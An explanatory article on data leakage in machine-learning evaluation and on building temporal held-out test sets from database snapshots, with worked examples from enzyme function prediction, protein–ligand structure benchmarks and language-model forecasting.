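# Temporal held-out test sets: using newly added data to detect leakage in machine-learning evaluation

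## Data leakage and why evaluators turn to newer data

A temporal held-out test set contains only items that became available after a machine-learning model's training data was frozen. Evaluators in biology, medicine, drug discovery, software and forecasting use these sets to measure how well a model does on items it cannot have seen. They also compare its scores on older and newer items to find out whether having seen the answers raised its scores on the older ones.

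A machine-learning model learns from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers start with a training set, such as hospital records that each note whether the patient survived, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the recorded answers. A good fit to those records proves little, because a program that stored them would fit perfectly. Developers therefore score the model on a test set, which plays no part in training. Many also keep a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers in a neural network. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) sets out this three-way division formally. The aim is to measure generalisation, which is performance on items that differ from the training data in a stated way. The kind of difference matters because a model can read new X-rays of patients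 in its training data well and still fail on new patients.

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information, in training or in its inputs, that it would not have in real use and that raises its test score. According to Ghani, Walsh and Wang in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, the usual result is over-optimistic test scores followed by much worse performance once the model is deployed. The part of a score due to leakage is called score inflation. Leakage is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They regarded this as a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on had checked only the papers' text, not their code. Their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to Roth (2026) in *Which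 Leakage Types Matter?*.

### Accuracy, AUC and the Brier score

Accuracy, one of three measures that recur in this literature, is the share of items a model gets right. It can overstate how good a model is. For example, in a hospital where 2% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 98% accurate.

AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that problem. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5, as does the model that predicts survival for everyone.

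The Brier score applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Four forms of leakage

The simplest form of leakage is a record that appears in both the training set and the test set. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) deliberately created this overlap in eight small tabular datasets by copying a fifth of the test rows, including the answers, into the training set. Sharma then compared each model with the same model trained without the copies. The copies raised AUC by an average of 1.5 points out of 100. The increase was 2.6 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can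 fit a small region around a single record, but only 0.7 for logistic regression, which fits one weighted sum to all records. These averages probably understate the effect on hard tasks, since several of the datasets were so easy that AUC was already close to its maximum without the copies. Roth also found, in a much larger collection of datasets, that algorithms gain more from duplicates the better they can fit individual records.

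Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but related records are harder to handle. Two records are related if knowing one reveals much about the other, as with two scans of one patient or two proteins from the same family. Joeres and colleagues give the example of predicting which missense variants are harmful. These variants are changes in DNA that swap one building block of a protein for another. If variants of the same protein appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score very well by predicting the most common label among that protein's training variants, without learning anything about the variant being tested.

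Data leakage affected a whole line of research on protein–protein interactions, where the task is to predict from two protein sequences whether the proteins bind to each other. Deep-learning methods typically reported accuracies of 95–99%. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, retrained six of them with dissimilar proteins in the training and test sets, and performance fell to chance. Later models have done somewhat better. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction*, tested a range of designs on a dataset built to reduce leakage and found that none exceeded an accuracy of about 65%. Models can therefore learn something from the sequences, but far less than the earlier papers suggested.

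In another form of leakage, the test record is new and has no related records in the training set, but one of its inputs dates from after the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension using, among other inputs, whether the patient took drugs against hypertension. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, examined the diagnostic codes that American hospitals use for billing and finalise only after discharge. Models given only these codes predicted death in hospital with an AUC of about 0.97. Among the most predictive codes were cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which are of little use for early warning. Ramadan and colleagues also checked 92 studies that used the same family of hospital databases to predict events within a single admission, and found that 37 had used that admission's codes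 as inputs.

An input corrected after the forecast date can leak information, just like an input that first became available after that date. An AI system named ERA produced retrospective forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations with an error 11% below that of the ensemble run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced nearly all of this advantage to data revisions. The ensemble's contributors had used the provisional counts available at the time, while ERA used the authorities' later, corrected counts. ERA's error was 31% lower where corrections had changed the last count before the forecast by more than a quarter, but the two were level where that count had changed by at most 1%. These findings don't show that the method was poor, and a revised version led the rankings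 the following season with forecasts submitted in real time.

The last form matters most for large language models, which train on text gathered from the web. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to take the viewpoint of some earlier date and forecast whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the training text runs into 2024, it contains news reports, company results and passing remarks that reveal the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026) use this example in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and stress that the question itself need never appear in training. Searching the training data for copies of the test questions would therefore miss this leakage.

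Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish this kind of leakage, which is in the model's parameters, from leakage through the inputs. One system can have both, because a model with a search tool may also find the answer while forecasting. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that a model had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% every time, when the retrieved documents were free of later information. The score improved to 0.108 when the documents plainly contained such information.

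### How a random split hides leakage

Most developers make their test set with a random split, shuffling one dataset and dividing it into training and test sets. A hypothetical model that has learned nothing and only looks up stored records shows what can go wrong. Given a yes/no question, it repeats the stored answer if its training set contains a copy of the question. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time.

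Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, and 30% of them have a copy in the training data. The model gets all 300 of those right, plus about 350 of the other 700, for an accuracy of 65%. On 1,000 new questions without copies, it gets about 500 right, or 50%. The first score is therefore inflated by 15 points, which can't be detected from that score alone. Reshuffling the same dataset doesn't help, because a similar share of test questions will have copies in training each time. Repeated random splits would each give about 65%, and the narrow error bars could make the inflated score look reliable.

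The same sum works for models with some real skill. If a share *c* of the test items has a copy in training and the model has an accuracy *a* on everything else, the test score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If *c* is 30% and *a* is 60%, the score is 72%. An evaluator who sees only that score cannot distinguish this model from one that has no copies to draw on and is right 72% of the time.

Bernett and colleagues did this calculation for a widely used set of human protein pairs. About 86.5% of the test pairs included a protein that the training set listed as almost always or almost never interacting, so a method could use this shortcut to classify them. A method that did so and guessed at random on the rest would reach 93.25% accuracy, close to what most of the published methods achieved in their tests.

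Researchers have also built look-up models. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) predicted how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein by averaging the measured values of the five most similar protein–molecule complexes in the training data. These predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the true values on a standard benchmark, which was competitive with some published deep-learning models. Nearly half of the benchmark's complexes (49%) had a close match in the training data. When they removed the close matches, the correlation fell to 0.653, still well above zero, presumably because looser resemblances also carry information. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports that a look-up baseline with no learned parameters matched the median result of leading models on another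 drug-discovery benchmark.

### Splitting by similarity or by date

One remedy is a similarity split, which keeps related items on the same side according to a stated measure and threshold. Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, the core ring structure, and biologists group proteins by family. According to Suay-García and Falcó (2026), in *Topological deep learning for drug–target interaction, virtual screening, and docking scoring*, scaffold splits test whether a model generalizes to new kinds of molecule, and family splits test whether it generalizes to new protein targets. However, the quality of a similarity split depends on its measure. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* points out that benzene and pyridine count as different scaffolds although they differ in a single atom.

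The other remedy is a temporal split, with earlier items for training and later ones for testing. This matches how people use models, since the training data is always older than the new case. A random split can train a model on later items and test it on earlier ones. *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS* cites earlier work on large datasets from the drug company Merck, in which temporal splits estimated a model's performance on compounds tested afterwards more accurately than random splits did. In more ordinary tabular data, the difference can be small. Roth measured an average effect of 0.023 AUC on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and practically none on datasets where little changes over time.

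A temporal held-out test set applies this idea to a model that already exists. The evaluator takes the training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to the model's training data, and tests only on items or answers that became available later. Material that did not exist at the cutoff cannot have been copied into the training data. The evaluator needs no access to that data, which outsiders often lack for commercial language models, and does not have to decide how closely a test item must match training text to count as leaked. The method also guards against answers absorbed from later text, which a search for duplicates would not catch. Zhang and Stadie assume in their theory that leakage is zero for any question resolved after the cutoff, provided the model is frozen, with no search tools and no further training on later material.

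Splitting data by date does not prevent the other two forms of leakage. A protein structure published this month may belong to a family with hundreds of older members, so evaluators still have to screen new items for relatives. A new record can also contain a late input, just as an old one can. Ramadan and colleagues split their hospital records by date of admission, and the AUC was still 0.97.

### Two uses of newer data

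Evaluators put newer items to two uses, and these differ in how much one has to assume.

The score on newer items measures performance without comparison to the score on older items. The look-up model gets 50% on the newer items, which is the accuracy anyone who relied on it would get. The score is a fair estimate for items of that kind and period if the evaluator has the right cutoff and has dealt with related items and late inputs.

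To detect leakage, evaluators calculate the before-and-after gap, which is the score on items dated before the training cutoff minus the score on items dated after it. A large gap suggests that the older score is inflated. For the look-up model, the gap is 65 − 50 = 15 points, which equals the score inflation only because the example assumes the model guesses equally well on old and new questions. In real evaluations, that assumption has to be justified, since newer items may differ in difficulty and a model may legitimately know more about some periods than others. A model with no leakage could show the same 15-point gap if it found the newer questions harder.

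## Building a test set from records added after a cutoff

Both uses of newer data start with items newer than the model's training cutoff. In a field with a large public database, an evaluator can collect such items by comparing two dated copies of the database. Since 2018, researchers who predict what enzymes do have built several test sets this way, all from the public protein database UniProt, but they have defined "new" differently.

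An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Biologists classify enzymes by the reactions they catalyse, using a four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) number in which each part narrows the one before. *ECPred* (Dalkiran, Rifaioglu and colleagues, 2018) uses 1.1.2.4 as an example. The first digit stands for the main class, oxidoreductases. Enzymes in 1.1 act on a CH-OH group, those in 1.1.2 do so with a cytochrome as the acceptor, and 1.1.2.4 is a particular lactate dehydrogenase. A prediction can therefore be right at the first level and wrong at the fourth. Some enzymes catalyse several reactions and have several EC numbers.

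Labels arrive much more slowly than sequences. In December 2022, UniProt gained 801,118 unreviewed sequences, while curators added only 388 to Swiss-Prot, the part they review by hand (Shi, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *Enzyme Commission Number Prediction and Benchmarking with Hierarchical Dual-core Multitask Learning Framework*).

### The snapshot procedure

A snapshot is a complete copy of a database as it stood on one day. The procedure has five steps:

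1. Fix the cutoff. If the model has parts with separate training data, use the latest of their cutoffs.
2. Take two snapshots, one from the cutoff and one from a later date.
3. Subtract the older snapshot from the newer one, keeping only what the older one lacks.
4. Remove exact copies, both of training items and within the new set.
5. Freeze the result. Save the items, their labels and the snapshot dates, and make no further choices about the model by looking at its scores on this set.

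Suppose a model was trained on every labelled record in a small protein database as of 1 January 2024. A year later, the database contains the twelve records below, where letters stand for sequences.

| Record | Sequence | EC number in January 2024 | EC number in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.1.2.4 | 1.1.2.4 |
| 2 | B | 3.1.3.16 | 3.1.3.16 |
| 3 | C | 3.5.1.4 | 3.5.1.4 |
| 4 | D | 2.7.7.18 | 2.7.7.18 and 3.6.1.41 |
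| 5 | E | none | 3.1.3.16 |
| 6 | F | none | none |
| 7 | G | 2.7.7.18 | 2.7.7.18 |
| 8 | H | record absent | 1.1.2.4 |
| 9 | I | record absent | 3.5.1.4 |
| 10 | B | record absent | 3.1.3.16 |
| 11 | J | record absent | 4.2.1.113 |
| 12 | K | record absent | none |

Subtracting by record leaves records 8 to 12. Record 12 has no answer to score against, and record 10 has the same sequence as record 2, so the test set consists of records 8, 9 and 11. Removing related but non-identical sequences would also require a similarity threshold.

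Subtracting by label gives five test items instead of three, because it also includes old records with new labels. Record 5 was already in the database in January 2024, but its EC number is new. Record 4 has gained a second EC number, so half of its answer is new.

For record 5, only the answer is new, because sequence E was publicly available before the cutoff. This matters for models built on a protein language model, which first learns general patterns from huge numbers of unlabelled sequences. *Accurate proteome-wide prediction of enzymes and catalytic sites using graph deep learning* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one trained on more than two billion sequences. Such a model's training data may include sequence E without its EC number. Record 5 is still a fair test of predicting new answers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar proteins.

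The older snapshot preserves the data that the model's developers had. Filtering the current database for records created after the cutoff would find records 8, 9 and 11 but miss record 5 and the new half of record 4. It would also misrepresent the training data if curators had since corrected or deleted older records.

### What counted as new in the enzyme test sets

Dalkiran and colleagues trained their model, ECPred, on the third UniProt release of 2017. Their test set included 30 proteins that were already in that release without an EC number but had one by the sixth release. They also included 30 well-studied proteins that still had no EC number, as non-enzymes. They kept all 60 out of training. Only the enzymes make this a temporal test, because the non-enzymes had no EC number in either release.

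ECPred found the complete EC number for three of the 30 enzymes (10%), compared with a corresponding figure of 99% on the validation data. This difference does not measure leakage, because the validation tested the classifier for each EC number separately, which is easier than finding the right number among hundreds. The new enzymes also had few close relatives among known enzymes, and Dalkiran and colleagues suggest that this was one reason curators had not labelled them earlier. A test set made of new labels on old records can therefore be unusually hard, because curators have already labelled the easy cases.

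Ng and colleagues also selected by label, but over a longer period. They compared the UniProt releases of February 2022 and April 2025 and took the entries with new EC numbers. This produced 3,378 proteins with experimentally determined structures and another 297 without. In the smaller group, they dropped labels assigned by UniProt's automatic rules so that the answers would rest on recent experimental evidence.

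Ng and colleagues used the larger test set, of 3,378 structures, to choose a setting for their model, EC-LMGraph. The model treats two building blocks of a protein as neighbours if they lie within a certain distance of each other. They tried eight distances on the test set and kept the one that scored best, 9 ångströms. Reporting the best of eight results inflates the score, though probably only slightly, since they chose only one setting this way and the set is large. Choosing the distance on validation data would have avoided the problem.

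Shi and colleagues subtracted by sequence. They trained on the February 2018 snapshot of Swiss-Prot, which had 469,134 records, and built one test set from the June 2020 snapshot (7,101 records) and another from February 2022 (10,614 records). They removed every sequence that appeared in training but did not filter out similar ones. Their training data treated proteins without an EC number as non-enzymes, so a protein like record 5 would have trained the model on the wrong answer. Removing all training sequences keeps such proteins out of the test. (When an evaluator subtracts one training snapshot from two later snapshots, the second test set will normally contain most of the first. Separate results for each period require subtracting the middle snapshot too.)

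An EC number can be new, as with record 11. A model that chooses from the EC numbers in its training data can't predict the full number for such a protein. Shi and colleagues left these proteins out of the scoring, so their results apply only to known functions. *How not to be seen* (Ma, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts the first three parts of the number when the full number is missing from the training data.

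### What was absent from training in New-392

New-392, a widely used benchmark, contains 392 enzyme sequences, six of them repeats. It accompanies CLEAN, a model trained on UniProt data from before April 2022. *Domain-aware enzyme classification via multiple instance learning* (Xiao, Ye and Tang, 2026) describes the sequences as having "177 EC numbers that were absent from the training data". This could mean that the sequences were new or that the EC numbers were. The test would be far harder if the EC numbers were new.

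The results of Xiao and colleagues rule out the second reading. They trained their models on CLEAN's data, which covers 5,242 EC numbers, and the models can output only those. If all 177 EC numbers had been missing from that data, the models could not have found any correct labels. Their best model had a recall of 0.587, meaning it found about 59% of the correct labels. At least roughly that share of the labels must therefore be EC numbers from the training data, so New-392 mostly tests known functions in new sequences.

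Xiao and colleagues also collected 987 enzymes that entered UniProt between May 2022 and October 2025 and did not overlap with the training data or New-392. They scored models on both sets by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's predictions that are correct. Every model they ran on both sets did better on the 987 enzymes. CLEAN scored 0.684 on them and 0.497 on New-392, while their own best model scored 0.747 and 0.554.

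Both sets come from the same database and postdate the training data, so leaked labels are unlikely to explain the difference of nearly 20 points. A more likely explanation is the mix of proteins. For example, 15% of the entries in New-392 have more than one EC number, compared with 8% of the 987. If one set had come from before the cutoff, a gap this large would have looked like strong evidence of leakage.

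### Which date to use

One item can have several dates. Suppose record 5 from the invented database has this history:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Created: researchers determine the sequence | May 2021 |
| Deposited: they submit it to the database | November 2021 |
| Released: the database makes it public | February 2022 |
| Answer first knowable: a preprint reports what the enzyme does | October 2023 |
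| Labelled: curators add the EC number | June 2024 |

With a cutoff of 1 January 2024, record 5 qualifies only by the date of its label. Whether that is enough depends on the training data. A model that learned functions only from the database's EC numbers could not have received the answer. If a language model was trained on text from the web, that text could include the preprint, so the evaluator should exclude the record for that model. It is safest to date each record by the earliest day its answer could have reached the model, though this leaves fewer test items.

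The last two dates can differ even without a preprint, because an answer may follow from what is already public. Cao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *EnzymeHunter* that their model assigned EC number 3.6.5.3, a type of GTPase, to a bacterial protein called elongation factor Tu-A. UniProt added the same number in April 2025, and they call this "unequivocal evidence" that the model can anticipate curators. The model did anticipate the label, but the protein already had three domains catalogued as belonging to GTP-binding elongation factors, and related proteins already had that EC number. A biologist could probably have given the same answer before April 2025, so this is weak evidence that the model can discover unknown functions.

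Choosing the right date is also difficult in software benchmarks, where a typical task is to fix a reported bug. According to Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the date that matters is when the bug report and its solution were published, not when a benchmark included them. For a model with a cutoff in June 2025, a report first published in August qualifies and one from May does not, even if the benchmark's maintainers add both in September. The repository's creation date is also a poor guide, since a repository can be years older than the bug. Even the publication date can be uncertain, because developers may discuss a bug in a public chat before anyone files a report, or prepare a security fix privately before disclosing it.

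### Keeping a test set usable

A test set has no permanent status as temporal. Jarmak defines eligibility for each pair of a task *t* and a model *m*:

*t* is eligible for *m* if and only if first public date of *t* > training cutoff of *m*

A task can therefore be a fair test for one model but may have been in the training data of the next. *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to two OpenAI models. A binder is a protein designed to attach to a chosen target. Software can generate hundreds of candidates, but laboratories can test only a few, so Lee and colleagues asked the models to write rules for picking the best ten. They evaluated the rules on designs that laboratories had already tested, and checked when the results for each target became public.

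| Targets | Designs | Results public | GPT-4o (cutoff 1 October 2023) | GPT-5.4 (cutoff 31 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 605 | October 2024 to October 2025 | used | excluded |
| Two peptide–HLA complexes | 137 | December 2024 | used | excluded |
| Four targets from BindCraft | 76 | October 2025 | used | excluded |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein | 1,030 | January 2026 | used | used |
| TREM2 | 100 | March 2026 | used | used |
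| RBX1 | 321 | April 2026 | used | used |

All ten targets postdate GPT-4o's cutoff, but only three could be used to test GPT-5.4. Lee and colleagues used only targets whose results and candidate designs had both become public after the cutoff. This rule excluded the four BindCraft targets because their designs were already public by then, even though their results came later.

Losing seven targets left only three, which is too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 helped. Averaged over those three, its best rules recovered 51.9% of the binders that a list of ten could contain, while ranking by a single existing score recovered 50.4%.

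The audit also shows that a paper's results can be public before the paper is. Test results for BoltzGen, a design program whose results Lee and colleagues used for development, were online on 27 October 2025, but the preprint describing them appeared on 24 November. An evaluator who relied on the preprint's date would have wrongly accepted those results as test data for a model with a cutoff in early November.

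A model's stated cutoff may be uncertain too. Jarmak notes that a provider may give a date without saying whether later fine-tuning used newer material. A cautious evaluator can use the model's release date instead. The version of GPT-4o in the binder study is dated 20 November 2024, more than a year after its stated cutoff. The stricter rule would exclude the first batch of EGFR results, from October 2024, but keep all the other results.

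A test set used to compare models has to postdate the latest training cutoff among them and exclude every model's training items. Shi and colleagues scored several tools on proteins added to Swiss-Prot in successive years. The accuracy of DeepEC, published in 2019, was about 29% lower in 2022 than in 2019, while that of their own model fell by less than 1%. But the sequences they removed from the tests were those in their own training data, which ended in February 2018. If DeepEC's training data ran later, it included some of the 2019 test proteins, and part of the decline could reflect inflated accuracy in 2019.

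A test set can leak into training data even if nobody publishes it as a benchmark, because later snapshots of the database contain its answers. Cao and colleagues' EnzymeHunter has two stages with different training cutoffs. The stage that assigns EC numbers was trained on CLEAN's data from before April 2022, so New-392 is still a temporal test for it. The stage that separates enzymes from non-enzymes was trained on Swiss-Prot as of April 2024, by which time the New-392 proteins could have entered the training data. Cao and colleagues therefore built New-1K from 1,256 sequences released after April 2024 to test the whole system.

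EnzymeHunter's F1 was 0.894 on New-1K but 0.568 on a benchmark that combines New-392 with 149 other enzymes. These scores are not directly comparable because 72% of the proteins in New-1K, the newer set, are non-enzymes, to which the system does not have to assign an EC number.

Maintainers can keep adding items and score each model only on those from after its cutoff, but then models released at different times are tested on different questions. A fixed set makes scores comparable over the years, but it becomes training material for later models. Jarmak recommends reporting results on currently eligible items and adding a fixed set only when a trend is needed. Merging several periods to get a larger sample can bring back items from before a model's cutoff. If maintainers store the dates and score for every item, they can recalculate the results when a provider corrects a cutoff or someone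 finds an earlier publication.

A record can be absent from the older snapshot and still be in a model's training data. Jarmak points out that the model's provider may obtain material before its public release, for example through an agreement with whoever produced it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking providers about such agreements, or avoid it by choosing questions whose answers nobody had at the cutoff.

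## Removing duplicates and related items from the new data

A question first answered after the cutoff can still be easy if it closely resembles an older one. Laboratories return to the same subjects for years, so new records in a scientific database are often very similar to older ones.

Structural biology has some of the clearest figures on this. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, which is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. The molecule that attaches is the ligand, and the hollow it sits in is the binding pocket. A ligand's pose is its position, orientation and shape within the pocket. Researchers who determine such structures by experiment deposit them in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. Developers train models on the archive to predict the poses of other ligands.

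Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that the PDB released between 30 September 2021 and January 2025. The first date is the training cutoff of four leading models. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 for its combined pocket and pose similarity to complexes released before the cutoff. Of the ligands in the new complexes, 75% scored above 50, compared with 87% for PoseBusters, a benchmark that developers commonly use.

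The 75% is what remained after Škrinjar and colleagues removed near-duplicates within the new data. They grouped complexes with the same ligands and with proteins that clustered together at 80% sequence identity, then kept one complex from each group. Without this step, a few popular proteins can dominate the average score. For example, 596 of the 19,239 complexes that Truong, Ballester and colleagues (2026) selected from the PDB in *NextTopDocker* contained the same viral protein. Removing near-duplicates still leaves some related complexes. The largest cluster in the data of Škrinjar and colleagues still had 171 structures of one coronavirus protein, each with a different small molecule.

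*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why new complexes resemble old ones. Chemists design new drugs for proteins that have been popular targets for years, and they also try existing drugs on new proteins. The paper therefore calls a split by date alone "not an ideal solution".

Screening for related items requires the training data or a good substitute for it, whereas comparing dates does not. For protein structures, an evaluator can use the PDB as it stood at the cutoff.

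### Sequence identity and clustering

The usual way to compare two proteins is to align their sequences so that similar stretches line up, then calculate their sequence identity, the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid. The evaluator drops a new protein if its identity to any training protein exceeds a chosen threshold.

Items with several parts need a rule for how many parts must match older data before the item is removed. *StoPred* describes a model that predicts how many copies of each protein chain a complex contains. Its developers trained it on complexes deposited before October 2023 and kept later ones for validation and testing. They then removed any test complex whose chains all matched chains in an older complex with more than 80% identity. A complex with three matching chains and one new chain therefore stayed in the test set.

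Comparing every pair of sequences in a large database is slow, so many researchers use programs such as MMseqs2, which cluster them with faster, approximate methods. These shortcuts can put two similar sequences into different clusters. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Refnd* with 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them growing. They clustered the peptides with MMseqs2 at 50% identity and assigned whole clusters to training or testing. A substantial share of the test peptides were still more than 50% identical to a training peptide.

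An exact alternative is to link every pair above the threshold and keep all linked items on the same side of the split. This can group dissimilar items, because peptide A may resemble B and B may resemble C even when A and C have little in common. Steshin (2023) reports in *Lo-Hi* that such chains typically connect 95% of the molecules in a drug-discovery dataset, so almost all of the data would have to stay on one side. Refnd, a program by Lavertu and colleagues, breaks large groups into smaller communities and then deletes any training item still linked to a test item. Because Refnd also finds links by an approximate method, a few pairs above the threshold remained.

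An evaluator testing a finished model can remove items only from the new data, not from the training data. This simplifies the task, because the evaluator only has to compare each new item with every training item and drop any new item whose similarity to a training item exceeds the threshold. Clustering is needed only to find repeats within the new data.

### Fingerprint similarity

Chemists compare small molecules by their fingerprints. A fingerprint is a string of ones and zeros that records which chemical fragments a molecule contains. In the common Morgan fingerprint, the fragments are the surroundings of each atom out to a set number of bonds. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is

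fragments in both ÷ fragments in at least one

If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. Some researchers instead use the Dice similarity, which divides twice the shared number by the sum of the two totals. For the same pair, this is 60 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.67. With a threshold of 0.6, the molecules would therefore count as related only under the Dice similarity.

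Researchers also disagree about where to put the threshold. Steshin treats a molecule as new if its Tanimoto similarity to every training molecule is below 0.4. This figure comes from a study in which 143 experts from drug regulators judged 100 pairs of molecules. At a similarity of about 0.4, half of the experts considered the two molecules dissimilar. By this criterion, many test molecules in standard benchmarks are not new. In a widely used HIV dataset, 56% of the test molecules had a similarity above 0.4 to at least one training molecule, even though the dataset's creators recommend a split by scaffold.

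Other thresholds are much looser. Škrinjar and colleagues studied four models, including AlphaFold 3, and report that its developers used a threshold of 0.85 in validation. Truong and colleagues call their split strict because no ligand appears in both the training and test sets, but they report only that similarities between training and test ligands did not exceed 0.99. No single threshold suits every purpose. Steshin notes that the right threshold for identifying molecules with the same activity varies greatly between protein targets, although chemists once hoped 0.85 would work.

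### Pocket and pose similarity

Screening proteins by sequence and ligands by fingerprint can miss related items that matter for predicting poses. Škrinjar and colleagues found many proteins that fell below the common threshold of 40% sequence identity but belonged to the same family as a training protein and bound their ligands in the same way. They also found ligands with fingerprint similarity below 0.85 whose poses were almost the same as those of training ligands in similar pockets.

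Their score therefore compares the pocket and the pose directly:

similarity = 100 × pocket coverage × SuCOS

Pocket coverage is the share of amino acids within 6 ångströms of the test ligand that align with amino acids within the same distance of the training ligand. *SuCOS is better than RMSD for evaluating fragment elaboration and docking poses* introduced SuCOS, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much two ligand poses overlap in shape and in the placement of chemical features. Each test ligand receives the score of its closest match in the training data.

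Multiplying pocket coverage by pose similarity gives a high score only when both the pocket and the pose are similar. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that pocket coverage lowers the score of a training ligand that binds elsewhere on the protein.

The screens can disagree. For example, in a hypothetical pair of complexes, the test protein and the training protein each have 300 amino acids and align along their whole length.

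| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence identity | 105 ÷ 300 | 35% | 40% | passes as new |
| Tanimoto similarity of ligands | 30 ÷ 60 | 0.5 | 0.85 | passes as new |
| Pocket coverage × SuCOS | 100 × (18 ÷ 20) × 0.8 | 72 | 50 | related |

The test pocket has 20 amino acids, 18 of which align with the training pocket. If 16 of the 20 are also the same amino acid, the pockets are 80% identical. The remaining 280 positions would then have 89 matches, or 32%. Because the pocket makes up only a fifteenth of the protein, it barely affects the overall identity of 35%. Real proteins can show the same pattern, since a change in the pocket is more likely to stop the protein working than a change elsewhere.

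Pocket similarity can matter more than sequence similarity even when the task is only to find the pocket. *zPocket* (2026) presents a model for this task and a temporal held-out test set called PocketWatch. According to *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), the model's accuracy hardly varied with sequence similarity, but was 0.803 (out of 1) for pockets at least 80% covered by a similar older structure and 0.327 for those less than 20% covered.

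A complex can score low on the similarity measure of Škrinjar and colleagues without being new. Pocket coverage measures only whether amino acids align, not whether they are the same, and the alignment can fail. The search also left out training complexes whose only ligands were longer chains, such as chains of amino acids or sugars. Even when a low score is accurate, the protein is often similar to one in the training data. For complexes scoring from 30 to 40, the closest training complex had on average more than 60% sequence identity and more than 80% pocket coverage. These complexes differed from the training data mostly in the ligand's pose.

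A good screen also depends on what the model has to predict. To predict how tightly ligands bind, Graber and colleagues combined similarity in protein structure, ligand fingerprint and ligand position in the pocket. They kept training complexes that resembled a test complex but had a clearly different binding strength. A model that copied the binding strength of such a training complex would get the test complex wrong, and these pairs can teach a model which small changes matter.

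### Total leakage and the closest pair

These measures compare two items at a time. To judge a whole split, an evaluator has to combine many comparisons into one number. DataSAIL, the splitting program by Joeres and colleagues, does so with a leakage score:

*L*(π) = Σ [π(*x*) ≠ π(*x*′)] · sim(*x*, *x*′) · κ(*x*) · κ(*x*′)

Here π is the split, which assigns each item to the training, validation or test set. The sum runs over all pairs of items *x* and *x*′, counting each pair once. The square bracket equals 1 if the two items are in different sets and 0 otherwise, so only similarity between items in different sets counts. The term sim(*x*, *x*′) is the pair's similarity on whatever measure the user chooses. DataSAIL saves computing time by treating clusters as single items, and κ is the number of items in a cluster, or 1 for an individual item. Dividing *L*(π) by the total similarity of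 all pairs gives a scaled score between 0 and 1.

DataSAIL looks for the split with the lowest total. Another approach is to cap the similarity of the closest pair, as Li and colleagues did in Leak-Proof PDBBind. They reorganised PDBBind, a collection of about 20,000 protein–ligand complexes, most with measured binding strengths, under these limits:

| Sets compared | Highest protein sequence identity | Highest ligand similarity (Dice) |
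|---|---|---|
| Training and validation or test | 50% | 0.99 |
| Validation and test | 90% | 0.99 |

The ligand limit excludes little more than identical molecules. Li and colleagues chose it partly to keep enough data in each set. They also reasoned that similar ligands may behave differently with different proteins, and that a model can learn from those differences.

Minimising the total similarity between test and training items can favour a different split from capping the similarity of any one pair. Suppose there are two test items and five training items, giving ten pairs. In split A, one pair has a similarity of 0.95 and the other nine have 0.1, for a total of 1.85. In split B, all ten pairs have a similarity of 0.4, for a total of 4. Minimising the total favours A, although one of its test items is almost a copy of a training item. A cap of 0.5 rejects A and accepts B. The cap protects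 better against a model that looks up the nearest training item. The total also counts weaker resemblances, which can add up if, for example, a model learns the most common answer for a whole family.

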